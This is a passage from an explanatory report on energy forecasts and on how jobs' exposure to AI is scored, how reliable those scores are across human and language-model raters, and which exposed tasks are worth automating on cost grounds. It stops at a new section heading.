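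Researchers have also measured what energy technology did after it was installed in homes. In *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018) studied a US government program that insulates low-income families' homes and replaces their old furnaces for free. They randomly selected some of more than 30,000 eligible households in Michigan and encouraged them to apply. They then compared this group's energy bills with those of the other households, which separated the effect of the work from any tendency of unusually thrifty families to sign up.

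The program chose improvements using an engineering model that predicted more than three times the savings the households achieved. The work cost about twice as much as the energy it saved was worth. The model apparently overstated what the improvements would do in real houses. Such gaps are commonly explained by people turning up the thermostat when heating gets cheaper, but the researchers found no sign of significantly warmer homes. User behavior mattered more before the work began. Despite repeated calls and visits, fewer than one in ten of the households encouraged to take part went through with a free upgrade.

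### Why the errors ran in opposite directions

Cost explains much of the difference between solar and hydrogen. Hoefnagels and colleagues estimated that electricity from large European solar plants cost 186 euros per megawatt-hour in the sunniest places and 411 in the least sunny. The International Renewable Energy Agency has since calculated that the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants worldwide fell by about 90 percent between 2010 and 2023. Sites that had needed a heavy subsidy became profitable without one. By contrast, Odenweller and Ueckerdt report that cost estimates for hydrogen electrolyzers rose because equipment and financing became more expensive.

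The size of the unit probably helps explain the costs. A solar panel is a small, standard product that a factory can make by the million, and the same panel works on a garage or in a desert power station. Manufacturers get frequent practice, and a buyer can start with a few panels. Large projects that engineers design individually usually run late and over budget. Hydrogen falls between the two because the core of an electrolyzer, a stack of cells, is modular, but much of the surrounding plant has to be designed for its site.

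Solar power also had existing customers, because it supplies the same electricity as a coal plant, over existing wires, to appliances people already own. A hydrogen producer needs storage, transport by pipeline or ship, and customers willing to convert their equipment. A steelmaker that replaces a blast furnace with one that runs on hydrogen cannot easily switch back if the fuel turns out to be scarce or expensive. Buyers have been cautious. According to the IEA, they signed agreements for about 1.7 million tonnes of low-emissions hydrogen in 2025, but only around a fifth of that volume was under firm contract.

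Permits and grid connections slow modular technologies too. The IEA credits faster permitting with some of solar's recent growth and lists slow permitting among hydrogen's problems. Solar projects fill the grid-connection queues in the United States, even though solar beat the forecasts worldwide. A panel may take a day to install, but a large solar farm cannot sell its power until someone has strengthened the local grid. Whether forecasters overestimated or underestimated solar therefore depends partly on the location and whether the grid there could carry the power.

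These explanations come after the fact and rest on a handful of cases. Part of the contrast may also reflect differences between the forecasters. The solar figures came from the IEA, a cautious agency that extended recent conditions into the future, whereas most of the hydrogen figures came from developers, who had an incentive to impress investors and subsidy programs. The IEA's own work suggests that this difference doesn't explain the whole contrast, because the agency repeatedly underestimated solar but overestimated hydrogen in its most ambitious scenario. Odenweller and Ueckerdt show that each successive version of its net-zero scenario has needed less electrolyzer capacity for 2030, partly because of hydrogen's setbacks and partly because electric vehicles and heating advanced faster than expected.

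## How is a job's exposure to AI scored, and how far can the score be trusted?

An exposure score starts from a judgment, rather than a measurement, of how much faster a worker could do a task with AI. People made some of these judgments and AI models made the rest. Most of the figures in circulation are based on judgments that Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, collected in 2023.

### The halving rule

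To count as exposed, a task must take at most half the time with AI at equal quality, meaning that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. Raters had to imagine a worker of average skill with a laptop and OpenAI's best language model of the time, which could take in about 2,000 words and knew nothing about the past year. They then chose one of four labels:

- E0, no exposure: AI saves less than half the time or lowers the quality. Tasks that need a lot of face-to-face contact also belong here.
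- E1, direct exposure: a chatbot alone halves the time, as it might for drafting a letter, translating it or summarizing a document of moderate length.
- E2, exposure through software: a chatbot alone is not enough, but it is easy to imagine software built on one that would be, such as a tool that searches a company's own files.
- E3, exposure through images: the task also needs a system that can read or create pictures.

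Eloundou and colleagues merged E3 into E2 for their analysis. A rater could label a task E2 by imagining a program that nobody had written yet, so the label is partly a guess about what software companies will build.

They called the 50 percent threshold somewhat arbitrary, and set it high because they expected real savings to be smaller than estimated. A task adds nothing to the score if AI cuts the time it takes by 40 percent, and a task that AI finishes instantly counts the same as a task that still takes half the time. The score therefore cannot provide a value for s, the average saving per task, in the calculation of labor saved.

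To score an occupation, they combined the labels in three ways. If e₁ is the share of its tasks labeled E1 and e₂ the share labeled E2 or E3, then

α = e₁

β = e₁ + 0.5 × e₂

ζ = e₁ + e₂

They treated α as a lower bound and ζ as an upper bound. In β, their preferred measure, tasks that need extra software count half because someone has to invest in building it.

### Customer service, scored by hand

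The table below applies the rule to a shortened, illustrative list of a customer service representative's tasks. One label comes almost directly from the raters' instructions, which used software that suggests live replies to customer service agents as an example of E2.

| Task | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Talk with customers to answer questions, take orders or hear complaints | E2 | Software could suggest replies during the call |
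| Keep a record of each contact | E2 | Software could write up the call and file it |
| Answer customers' letters and emails | E1 | A chatbot can draft the reply |
| Check whether a warranty covers a claim | E1 | A chatbot can answer questions about a document |
| Refund money or correct a bill | E2 | The software would need access to the accounts |
| Compare returned goods with the order | E0 | Someone has to handle the goods |

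Two of the six tasks are E1 and three are E2, so α is 33 percent, β is 58 percent and ζ is 83 percent.

Another rater could reasonably disagree. They might score record-keeping as E1 because a representative could paste a call transcript into a chatbot and ask for a summary. That would raise α to 50 percent and β to 67 percent but leave ζ unchanged. Or they might score refunds as E0 if they think ordinary billing software already makes refunds so quick that AI adds nothing. That would lower the original β to 50 percent and the original ζ to 67 percent. Eloundou and colleagues found that raters had trouble with tasks that, like refunds, another technology already handles, tasks for which custom or regulation calls for human judgment, and tasks such as negotiations, where several people would have to change their habits.

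Counting tasks equally also ignores how much time each one takes. Suppose that talking with customers takes 60 percent of the hours and each of the other tasks takes 8 percent. Weighted by hours, α drops to 16 percent while ζ rises to 92 percent. Calculating the labor saved requires each task's share of hours, but Eloundou and colleagues either weighted all tasks equally or gave tasks that O*NET calls "core" twice the weight of the rest. They admitted that ignoring the importance of tasks produced some curious results, including a fairly high score for barbers.

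### The 80 percent headline

In the best-known result, from 2023, about 80 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least 10 percent of tasks exposed, and about 19 percent were in occupations with at least half exposed. Both figures use β. An occupation could count toward the 80 percent even if nine-tenths of its tasks were not exposed.

The 19 percent depends heavily on how much weight E2 gets. By the human raters' labels, only 3 percent of workers had over half their tasks exposed to a chatbot alone. When exposure through software and image systems was counted in full, the same labels put the share with at least half their tasks exposed as high as 49 percent.

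The raters were the researchers themselves and annotators who had experience reviewing the output of OpenAI's models. They knew AI well but had no special knowledge of most of the jobs. The International Labour Organization later started instead with 1,640 workers' judgments of 2,861 tasks, had experts review them, and trained a model to extend the results to other tasks, according to *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). Workers know what their jobs involve but may know less about what AI can do.

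Eloundou and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate the tasks. It agreed with the human ratings 81 percent of the time on whether a task was E1, but chance alone would produce about 75 percent agreement, because GPT-4 and the humans each applied the label to only about one task in seven. They agreed 82 percent of the time on whether a task was exposed at all, with or without extra software, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. The ratings are therefore much more reliable about whether AI could ever help with a task than about whether a chatbot was already enough.

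### Other ways to score a job

Before chatbots became popular, researchers built indices of exposure to AI in other ways. Felten, Raj and Seamans took ten applications of AI, such as image recognition, and asked survey respondents whether each could be used for any of the 52 abilities that O*NET lists, such as finger dexterity or oral expression. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that there were 2,000 respondents, recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs. An occupation scores high if it relies on abilities that the respondents linked to AI. The scores are standardized, so a score of 1 means one standard deviation above the average occupation and can't be read as a share of the work.

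Webb matched the text of AI patents with descriptions of tasks. This method doesn't rely on anyone's opinion, but it measures what inventors tried to patent, which may never have worked. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock used a rubric to score work activities on their suitability for machine learning. That rubric became the model for the 2023 one.

Exposure indices often disagree. Lund and colleagues cite an analysis by Frank and colleagues of a decade of exposure measures, which found that they were weakly and sometimes negatively correlated. Some of this disagreement is appropriate, since an index of exposure to robots should rank a roofer above a translator. But "exposed to AI" therefore means different things in different indices, and two rankings may conflict because they cover different technologies.

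In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) use a newer index to try to anticipate what AI will learn. They rated 17,951 tasks on how easily developers could train a model on them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and gets a score for each result. Tasks rated high if a computer could simulate the setting and check the outcome. Power plant operators rank high on this index but low on the 2023 scores, while the reverse is true of musicians and chief executives. The researchers present the index as a guide to where pressure on jobs may build next and say that it does not predict employment.

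### Changing the rater

Rating thousands of tasks by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use language models. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) tested how much the choice of model matters by giving the 2023 rubric and the same task descriptions to three newer models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Mean exposure ranged from 14 to 51 percent depending on the model, and two models agreed on as few as 57 percent of the labels. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, one model placed 3 percent of occupations at serious risk and another placed 51 percent.

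This spread apparently arises because the models differ in how they interpret "half the time" and how readily they count on software that does not exist. Progress in AI between 2023 and the new ratings does not explain it. All three models used the same rubric, which assumes an AI with a 2,000-word limit and no knowledge of recent events, and GPT-4's mean β in 2023, 34 percent, falls within their range.

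The choice of model can change the conclusions of other research, because economists use exposure scores to test whether employment has fallen more in exposed jobs. When Yin and colleagues ran such a test on US counties with scores from different models, the estimated effect ranged from significantly negative to positive but insignificant.

One might hope that the models at least rank occupations in the same order. Yin says they "barely correlate with each other." Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, for example, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower. Other researchers have found far better agreement:

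| Ratings compared | Correlation between models across occupations |
|---|---|
| 2023 rubric, three newer models, US tasks (Yin and colleagues) | Very low, by Yin's description |
| Same four labels, five models, 1,605 Chinese occupations | 0.66 to 0.86 |
| Eight-part rubric, main model against two others, US tasks (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink) | 0.97 with each |

The Chinese ratings come from *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026), which ran each model five times on whole occupations. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink had each model first decide whether a task needed a physical body. Tasks that did scored zero, and these made up 44 percent of the total. The models agreed on this decision about 95 percent of the time, so much of the 0.97 may reflect how easy it is to tell physical work from desk work, such as a stonemason's job from a payroll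 clerk's. The models' average scores still ranged from 29 to 33 out of 100.

Broad rankings, such as office work above construction, are probably sound, but the order within office work is much less reliable. Lund and colleagues report that scores from the models in Yin's test differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix physical and mental work, and least for purely physical or purely linguistic work. Customer service is mostly talk and text, so its high rank is more reliable than most.

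A single model can also label the same task differently depending on its temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) changed the temperature from 0 to 1 and found different labels for more than 20 percent of tasks. When they gave the model news stories and research about what AI can do, and facts about the workplace, the labels changed for fewer than 1.6 percent. Consistent labels can still be wrong, particularly if the news stories repeat companies' advertising. But where the extra evidence changed a label, both human and AI judges preferred the new one in over 72 percent of cases.

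The same three researchers have since used seven models to rate all of O*NET for exposure to a 2026 system that can browse the web and work in ordinary office programs. In *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), they find that their scores differ most from the 2023 scores on E2, the tasks that need further software. Their index, adjusted to match records of AI use, shows fewer exposed workers than the 2023 index if E2 counts half, but more if only E1 counts. They say no data can settle how much weight E2 deserves.

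That is true for a score with no date and no stated purpose. An estimate of technical potential should count E2 in full, because the definition ignores whether anyone has built the equipment. The time it takes to write and install the software belongs in the adoption term. The half weight in β mixes a little adoption into the estimate of technical potential, much as the 30 percent cutoff for wind mixed in some economics. ζ is therefore closer to technical potential, and it is also the score on which human and AI raters agreed most in 2023.

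### Letting AI try the work

Researchers can also test AI on the work itself. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced GDPval, a test that uses tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. At launch, the best model equaled or beat the professional in just under half the comparisons. That December, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.2 did so in 71 percent of them, and models have improved since.

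The Remote Labor Index is a harder test because AI has to finish entire freelance projects. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, data analysis and web apps. They represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's, and AI passes only if its version is at least as good and a client would accept it.

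When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October 2025, the best system passed on 2.5 percent of projects (six of 240). By July 2026 the best result was 16.1 percent, or about 39 projects, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Developers have released stronger models since July, so the figure is probably higher now.

The index measures automation of a whole project, while exposure includes augmentation of any part of it, so a score of 16 percent doesn't prove that the exposure ratings are inflated. The human raters of 2023 gave web and digital interface designers a ζ of 100 percent, yet AI failed at most of the freelance projects, many of them in design. Both results are possible because a client might reject a website that AI built on its own, while a designer who started from that version could finish in half the time.

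The projects are also weak evidence about customer service, since none involves answering a company's calls. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (2026), Brand and Burnham reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test, APEX-Agents. They expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness at work, but point out that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. None of the tests requires finding out what is wanted, which takes up much of an employee's time. In the freelance projects, for example, the client has already decided what to order.

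Mertens and colleagues came closer to testing the exposure ratings by having workers judge language models' output on a wide range of tasks. According to the summary by Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, models could complete about half the tasks accessible to them with at least average human quality. In the 2023 ratings, ζ covered 47 to 56 percent of all tasks. The accessible tasks only roughly match those covered by ζ, but if they were the same, AI could do about a quarter of all tasks at that standard without help. That is much less than ζ but far more than the Remote Labor Index suggests, probably because a single task is easier than a 25-hour project.

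### Where the 2023 scores are now too low

The 2023 raters gave many tasks half credit because the necessary software did not exist. Companies have since built much of it, and general-purpose systems now do some of what once needed a special program. Mouchel and colleagues rewrote the definition of E1 for this reason. If all the imagined software now existed, the human raters' β for the average occupation would rise from 30 percent to 46 percent, which was their ζ, even if nobody changed their opinion about which tasks AI could help with. The β in the customer service example would rise from 58 to 83 percent.

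Other tasks scored zero because they require physical work, which a language model can't do. Eloundou and colleagues listed 34 occupations with no exposed tasks, including dishwashers, stonemasons and pile-driver operators. Sartor and colleagues have since used Felten's ability-based method to build an index of exposure to robots, in which pile-driver operators rank first of 774 occupations. Sartor and colleagues assume that robots will learn to handle unfamiliar objects and places, so they describe the index as an upper bound.

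Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) measures exposure by what robots can already do. It estimates that three-quarters of physical tasks are exposed, or 34 percent of all working hours in the United States, though mostly in limited settings. Including language models raises the exposed share to about 80 percent of working hours. By this measure, driving and warehouse work are highly exposed, while nursing and general repair are not. The 2023 researchers did not set out to measure robots, so a zero in their data is not evidence that a job is safe from automation.

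Old underestimates can also carry over into newer measures. Anthropic's observed exposure counts AI use for a task only if the task's 2023 β rating was at least one half. A task that the raters labeled E0 therefore still counts as zero, even if people now use Claude for it.

### The government's categories

In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published its own classification, described in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. The Bureau combined five sources. Three measure what AI could do: the scores of Felten and colleagues, those of Eloundou and colleagues, and a set by Eisfeldt and colleagues, who had GPT-3.5 apply the 2023 rule. The other two, from Anthropic and Microsoft, draw on records of how people use Claude and Copilot.

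Because the sources use different scales, the Bureau converted each score to a percentile rank, the percentage of occupations that score lower in the same source. For each occupation, it then took the median rank across the three theoretical sources and the median rank across the two based on use. It used a clustering algorithm to sort all 831 occupations by these two medians into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. For 75 occupations, the Bureau estimated at least one missing rank from the other data.

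Using several sources makes the result less dependent on any one rater, but the sources are not independent. Eisfeldt's scores use the 2023 rule and Anthropic's measure uses the 2023 ratings as a filter, so three of the five share any flaws in that approach. Percentile ranks avoid the 3.6-fold disagreement over levels of exposure only by discarding the levels. If AI improved enough to double every occupation's score, no occupation would change rank. The categories are still useful for showing where to look first.

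The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that an exposure category is not a forecast of employment, wages, productivity or AI adoption, or an estimate of how many workers AI will replace. It adds that the theoretical sources assume AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics makes its employment projections separately. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, it explains that it assumes technology will progress at about its historical pace, though it acknowledges that AI may speed this up. It adjusts an occupation's projection for AI only where it finds convincing evidence, and it keeps those adjustments conservative.

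The technology news site TechInformed counts 206 occupations in the very high category, about a quarter of the total. They include both web developers and customer service representatives, yet the Bureau projects that employment will grow nearly 4 percent by 2035 for web developers and fall 5 percent for customer service representatives. The Bureau expects computers to handle more customer conversations, but it also expects the spread of AI to create some of the demand for workers in computing as a whole.

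Both projections could come true even if AI saved the same share of labor in each job. Suppose it saves 20 percent by 2035. Customer service employment would fall 5 percent if demand for customer service grew by 19 percent, and web developer employment would rise 4 percent if demand for web work grew by 30 percent. If AI saved half the labor instead, demand for web work would have to more than double for the Bureau's projection to be right.

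## Which exposed tasks are worth automating?

An exposed task is worth automating if the full cost of using AI is less than the cost of the labor it saves. For a task that a firm does n times a year, the condition is

F/n + r + k + p × m < W

F is the yearly cost of building and maintaining the system, r is the cost of running the model once, and k is the cost of checking one result. p is the share of results that are wrong, and m is the cost of correcting a wrong one. W is the cost of the labor that AI saves each time. F/n, the fixed cost per run, falls as the system is used more, just as a wind farm's capital cost per unit of electricity falls as its output grows.

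Suppose a customer service representative costs $30 an hour and takes ten minutes to answer a written question, so W is $5. An AI system costs $200,000 a year to build and maintain, plus 10 cents per question to run. Checking an answer takes two minutes, which costs $1. One answer in ten is wrong and costs $8 to correct, which averages 80 cents per question.

| Cost per question | Small firm (10,000 questions a year) | Large firm (1,000,000 a year) |
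|---|---:|---:|
| Building and maintenance | $20.00 | $0.20 |
| Running, checking and correcting | $1.90 | $1.90 |
| Total cost of AI | $21.90 | $2.10 |
| Labor saved | $5.00 | $5.00 |

The task is equally exposed at both firms, but only the large one should automate it. The system breaks even at about 65,000 questions a year. If the small firm could rent a ready-made system for $3,000 a year instead, its total cost per question would fall to $2.20, and automation would save it money too. If half the answers were wrong, however, running the system and checking and correcting its answers would cost $5.10 per question, and automation wouldn't save money at a firm of any size.

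Some newer exposure measures include cost. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) rates tasks country by country and counts technology only if it works at sufficient quality, reliability and "effective cost." Such a score is already partly an estimate of economic potential, so multiplying it by the share of tasks worth automating would count cost twice.

### Computer vision at 2023 prices

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, applied a cost test to computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They searched O*NET by hand and found 420 tasks that a vision system might do, such as checking products at the end of an assembly line. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a worker has to be, then calculated how much data and computing a system would need to match that accuracy. They added the cost of engineers and compared the total over five years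 with what firms of different sizes pay people to do the task.

In one study's example, a bakery has five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year, who spend about 6 percent of their work checking ingredients. A system that spotted spoiled food could save about $14,000 a year. The engineering alone would cost $1,765,000 up front and $242,840 a year after that. At the study's 5 percent discount rate, this comes to about $2.9 million over five years, so a firm would need around 220 bakers for the savings to cover it. The small bakery would also have trouble realizing the savings, because the time saved is less than a third of one job, spread over five people.

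Svanberg and colleagues estimated that 36 percent of jobs in US non-farm businesses had at least one task exposed to computer vision, but only 8 percent had one that was worth automating. Vision tasks accounted for 1.6 percent of workers' compensation, and those worth automating accounted for 0.4 percent, or 23 percent of the compensation for vision tasks. Even a company with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

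The result depends heavily on the cost of building a system. Varying one cost at a time raised the share from 23 percent to at most 33 percent. With free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the share was 49 percent, and it was 88 percent if a single system could do each task for the whole US economy. The main engineering estimate came from one case study of a forecasting project, not a vision system, and the researchers applied it to every task.

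The same team's summary for Brookings, *The last mile problem in AI*, predicted a disruptive first phase, as firms automated the tasks that were already profitable to automate, and then a slower phase that depended on lower costs or new business models. The researchers doubted that general-purpose models would entirely replace specialized ones, because firms keep many of their images private and because they suspected that rising training costs would slow progress.

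Progress has been faster than the paper projected. General-purpose models now read images, so a firm can often send one a photograph with written instructions instead of training its own system. For tasks that can be done this way, the 49 percent case is probably a better guide than the 23 percent one, and the 88 percent case may be better still. The firm still has to install cameras, connect the model to its equipment and deal with mistakes. The original 23 percent is best read as an estimate for custom-built systems in 2023.

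*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, a follow-up study by some of the same researchers, allows for AI doing only part of a task. For a task with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a part is defective, a small system can replace about 80 percent of the labor. Raising that to 91 percent takes four times the data, five times the training steps and a model 20 times as large. Because the last few points of accuracy are so expensive, firms may do best to stop at about 80 percent and leave the difficult cases to people.

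By this method, automation worth its cost would save a firm building its own systems 10.8 percent of what it pays for vision tasks, with 2.4 points from full automation and 8.4 from partial automation. If all the firms in an industry group shared each system, the figure would be 96.7 percent. The technology is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from sharing the fixed cost. These figures measure pay saved, so they are not directly comparable with the 23 percent, which counts all the pay for any task worth automating. They also rely on the 2024 study's costs for engineers, data and computing, so they do not show how much cheaper AI has become.

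### What a model costs to run

Running costs were small even in 2023. Svanberg and colleagues assumed 34 cents for an hour of computing, with the processor busy 85 percent of the time. That comes to at most $800 a year to replace a full-time worker's hours, or about $240 for the bakery's ingredient checks.

Language models have become much cheaper to use. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. In July 2024 it introduced GPT-4o mini, which came close to the original GPT-4 on many tests and cost 15 cents and 60 cents. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test.

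Suppose that answering a customer takes 10,000 tokens of input, including the customer's history and the company's rules, and 500 tokens of output. That would have cost 33 cents at GPT-4's launch price and about a fifth of a cent at GPT-4o mini's. If a representative who costs $30 an hour spends one minute checking the answer, that adds 50 cents. At the lower model price, further price cuts hardly affect whether the task is worth automating. Better accuracy can matter much more, because it reduces the cost of corrections and may let the employer check fewer answers.

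Token prices matter more for long tasks. An AI agent that works for hours, rereading files and retrying failed steps, can use many millions of tokens. At an illustrative $5 per million, 10 million tokens cost $50. That is worth paying if the agent saves a day of work that costs $240, but not if it saves only an hour of that work. Cheaper tokens can therefore make some long tasks worth automating that were not before.

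### From vision tasks to the whole economy

The 23 percent figure became influential because Daron Acemoglu used it to estimate how much AI would raise US productivity. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) applies a version of Hulten's theorem, under which the gain is roughly the share of the economy affected multiplied by the average cost saving in that share.

| Step | Multiply by | Result |
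|---|---:|---:|
| Share of work exposed to AI, weighted by pay | | 19.9% |
| Exposed work worth automating | 23% | 4.6% |
| Reduction in the total cost of that work | 14.4% | 0.66% |

The exposed share comes from ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. For the cost reduction, Acemoglu averaged the results of experiments with customer service agents and with people doing writing tasks, and got a labor saving of 27 percent. Labor makes up a little over half the cost of the work, so the total cost falls by 14.4 percent. The final figure, 0.66 percent, is the productivity gain over a whole decade.

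Without the adjustment for labor's share of costs, the calculation gives the labor saved, which is 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27, or about 1.2 percent of all work. This is small given that a fifth of work is exposed, and much of the reduction comes from the 23 percent vision figure. If 49 percent of exposed work were worth automating, the productivity gain would be 1.4 percent, and at 88 percent it would be 2.5 percent.

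The vision figure was poorly suited to this calculation. It measured how often a firm should build a custom system to replace people in visual tasks, but most of the exposed work in the calculation involves language. The experiments also measured how much AI helped people who were still doing the work, not how often it could replace them. A firm can rent a language model without paying anything close to $1,765,000 to build one. The figure also reflected 2023 costs, while the projection covers ten years. In Svanberg and colleagues' simulation, half of vision work, measured by pay, would be worth automating by 2026 if costs halved every year, but less than half would be by 2042 if costs fell 10 percent a year.

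Acemoglu lowered his upper estimate of the gain from 0.71 percent, in the draft that Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quoted in April, to 0.66 percent. He argued that even this might be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn. Many other tasks depend on context and have no clear measure of success, and allowing for them brought the gain below 0.53 percent. AI has since become much better at difficult tasks, which weakens that argument, although success is still hard to measure in many jobs.

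The saving per task matters as much as the share of tasks worth automating, because the calculation multiplies the two. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's estimate with one by Anthropic and attributes the whole gap to their different figures for this saving. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the calculation is presented as covering AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ones, such as faster research. This is a serious objection to the productivity forecast, but it has less bearing on how many existing tasks are worth automating today. Faster research would, however, lower costs and expand what AI can do.

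### Working out the cost from who uses AI

Employers rarely publish the full cost of using AI, including checking, training and disruption. *Beyond Exposure* (Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues, 2026) therefore infers that cost from workers' use of AI. It uses a German survey that asks employees about AI and links their answers to data on them and their workplaces.

They begin with comparative advantage, which here means AI's advantage over a particular worker once both have been paid for. In simple terms, AI is worth using if

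cost of using AI ÷ AI's output < wage ÷ worker's output

A task's exposure is evidence of what AI can produce, but not of whether using it would save money. Suppose two employees each earn $30 an hour and write letters of equal quality. Their exposure is identical because they do the same task, but one writes ten letters an hour, at $3 each, and the other writes five, at $6 each. If a letter written with AI costs $4, including the time spent on instructions and checking, AI is worth using in place of the slower writer but not the faster one.

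Lindenlaub and colleagues first estimate how productive workers are relative to their pay, then convert exposure scores into estimates of AI's productivity. They infer the cost of using AI for each task from actual adoption, a method economists call revealed preference. In the letter-writing example, suppose workers whose letters cost more than $4 tend to use AI and the rest tend not to. A researcher can then infer, without seeing a bill, that a letter written with AI costs about $4. If workers rarely use AI even where it is productive and labor is expensive, the inferred cost is high.

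The resulting index accounts for almost 60 percent of the variation in AI adoption across occupations, compared with 14 percent for a model that uses exposure alone. The two approaches differ substantially for about 30 percent of workers. The index does better because occupations with similar exposure can differ in the cost of using AI and in how much output employers get for the wages they pay.

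The comparison somewhat favors the index over exposure. The index infers costs from adoption data and is then tested on how well it explains adoption, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. A stricter test would infer the costs from one group of workers, or one year, and use them to predict adoption in another.

The 14 percent may also be unusually low. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed US workers about which tasks they use AI for and found that some exposure scores explain roughly half of the variation in adoption. Exposure scores can still be far off for a single occupation. In an example from Equitable Growth, the research organization that published the work, only 16.8 percent of medical secretaries use AI, although their exposure would predict 61 percent.

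An inferred cost can include anything that discourages use, such as a privacy rule, a lack of training or a manager who forbids it. The 2024 round of the German survey covered about 9,800 employees. BAuA, the country's federal institute for occupational safety and health, reported that firms lagged behind their employees' expectations in formally introducing AI. A high inferred cost may therefore mean that the employer has not provided a tool, rather than that the tool would lose money, and the inferred cost could fall quickly if the employer changed its policy. The index also predicts whether workers use AI at all, and many who use it still do the task themselves.

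### Tasks done in sequence

So far, each task has passed or failed the cost test on its own. Lund and colleagues object that a list of separate tasks leaves out the connections between them. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) includes those connections by modeling work as a series of steps that must all succeed before the job is finished.

If AI does a single step, a person has to give it instructions and check the result, and AI tries again until it succeeds. Let t be the time a person spends on one attempt and q the chance that it succeeds. The average time needed is then t/q. If AI does several steps in a row, which the researchers call a chain, the person checks only the last one. The chain takes

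t(last step) ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

A longer chain fails more often but needs only one check per attempt.

In one example, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the units are minutes, a person needs 8 minutes for each of the easier steps. AI succeeds at an easier step 70 percent of the time, and each attempt takes 6 minutes of a person's time, so using AI for one step takes 6/0.7, or 8.6 minutes on average, which is slower than doing it by hand. But if the two easier steps come one after the other, AI can do both before anyone checks, so an attempt at both still takes 6 minutes of a person's time. Using AI for the pair then takes 6/(0.7 × 0.7), or 12.2 minutes on average, compared with 16 by hand. If a difficult step separates them, doing the whole job by hand is faster, even though the same share of the job is exposed to AI.

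A chain can also include a step that AI does badly:

| Step | By hand | One AI attempt | Chance of success | Cheapest alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | Person, 25 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | Person, 6 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | AI, 4.4 |

Choosing the cheaper option for each step gives a total cost of 35.4. If AI does all three steps in a chain, the total is 4/(0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90), or 15.6. The chain is cheaper even though it fails almost three times in four, because each failure costs only 4 and AI takes over the first step, which is expensive both to do by hand and to check separately.

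The 2023 exposure scores can understate how much labor AI could save, even if every rating is correct. Raters judge each task alone and may label a step unexposed, although the firm does best to automate it along with the steps before and after it.

The model often overstates the value of chains because it assumes that checking the last step takes no longer when AI has also done the earlier ones, and that the checker will recognize a failure. Someone who reads a finished report may not notice that AI used the wrong data three steps earlier. Demirer and colleagues point out that longer chains can still be worthwhile if the extra checking takes less work than handling the added step separately. But a mistake that nobody catches can do far more harm than having to try again, especially if it reaches a customer.

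The researchers looked for chains of adjacent steps done with AI, using Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. They matched these records to tasks in O*NET and to 13,482 steps in documented business processes. Steps done with AI tend to be next to each other. When similar steps appear in different workflows, AI is more likely to be used for the one whose neighboring steps are also done with AI. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, those where the exposed steps are scattered use less AI. O*NET does not list tasks in the order that people do them, so the researchers had a language model arrange them. Practitioners had recorded the order of steps in the business processes, but many of those steps had no close match in O*NET. The finding is more believable because both sources show the same clustering despite having different weaknesses.

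Handing over work also takes time. A university could pay someone less than a professor to wipe the board, but the lecture would have to stop while the professor found that person and explained what to do. When a customer service chatbot passes a difficult case to a representative, the representative has to find out what the customer has already said. On a short call, this could use up most of the time the chatbot saved. But AI can also shorten handovers by writing the summary, so Demirer and colleagues do not predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

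When tasks form a chain, the share of work worth automating can also rise suddenly as AI improves. Demirer and colleagues give a two-step example in which AI quality varies from 0 to 1. The firm uses no AI below 0.5, uses it only for the easier step between 0.5 and about 0.92, and uses it for both steps just above that. An employer might therefore try several improved models without changing how it divides the work, then automate a whole sequence of tasks after one more small improvement.

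## How much of the exposed work is AI used for today?

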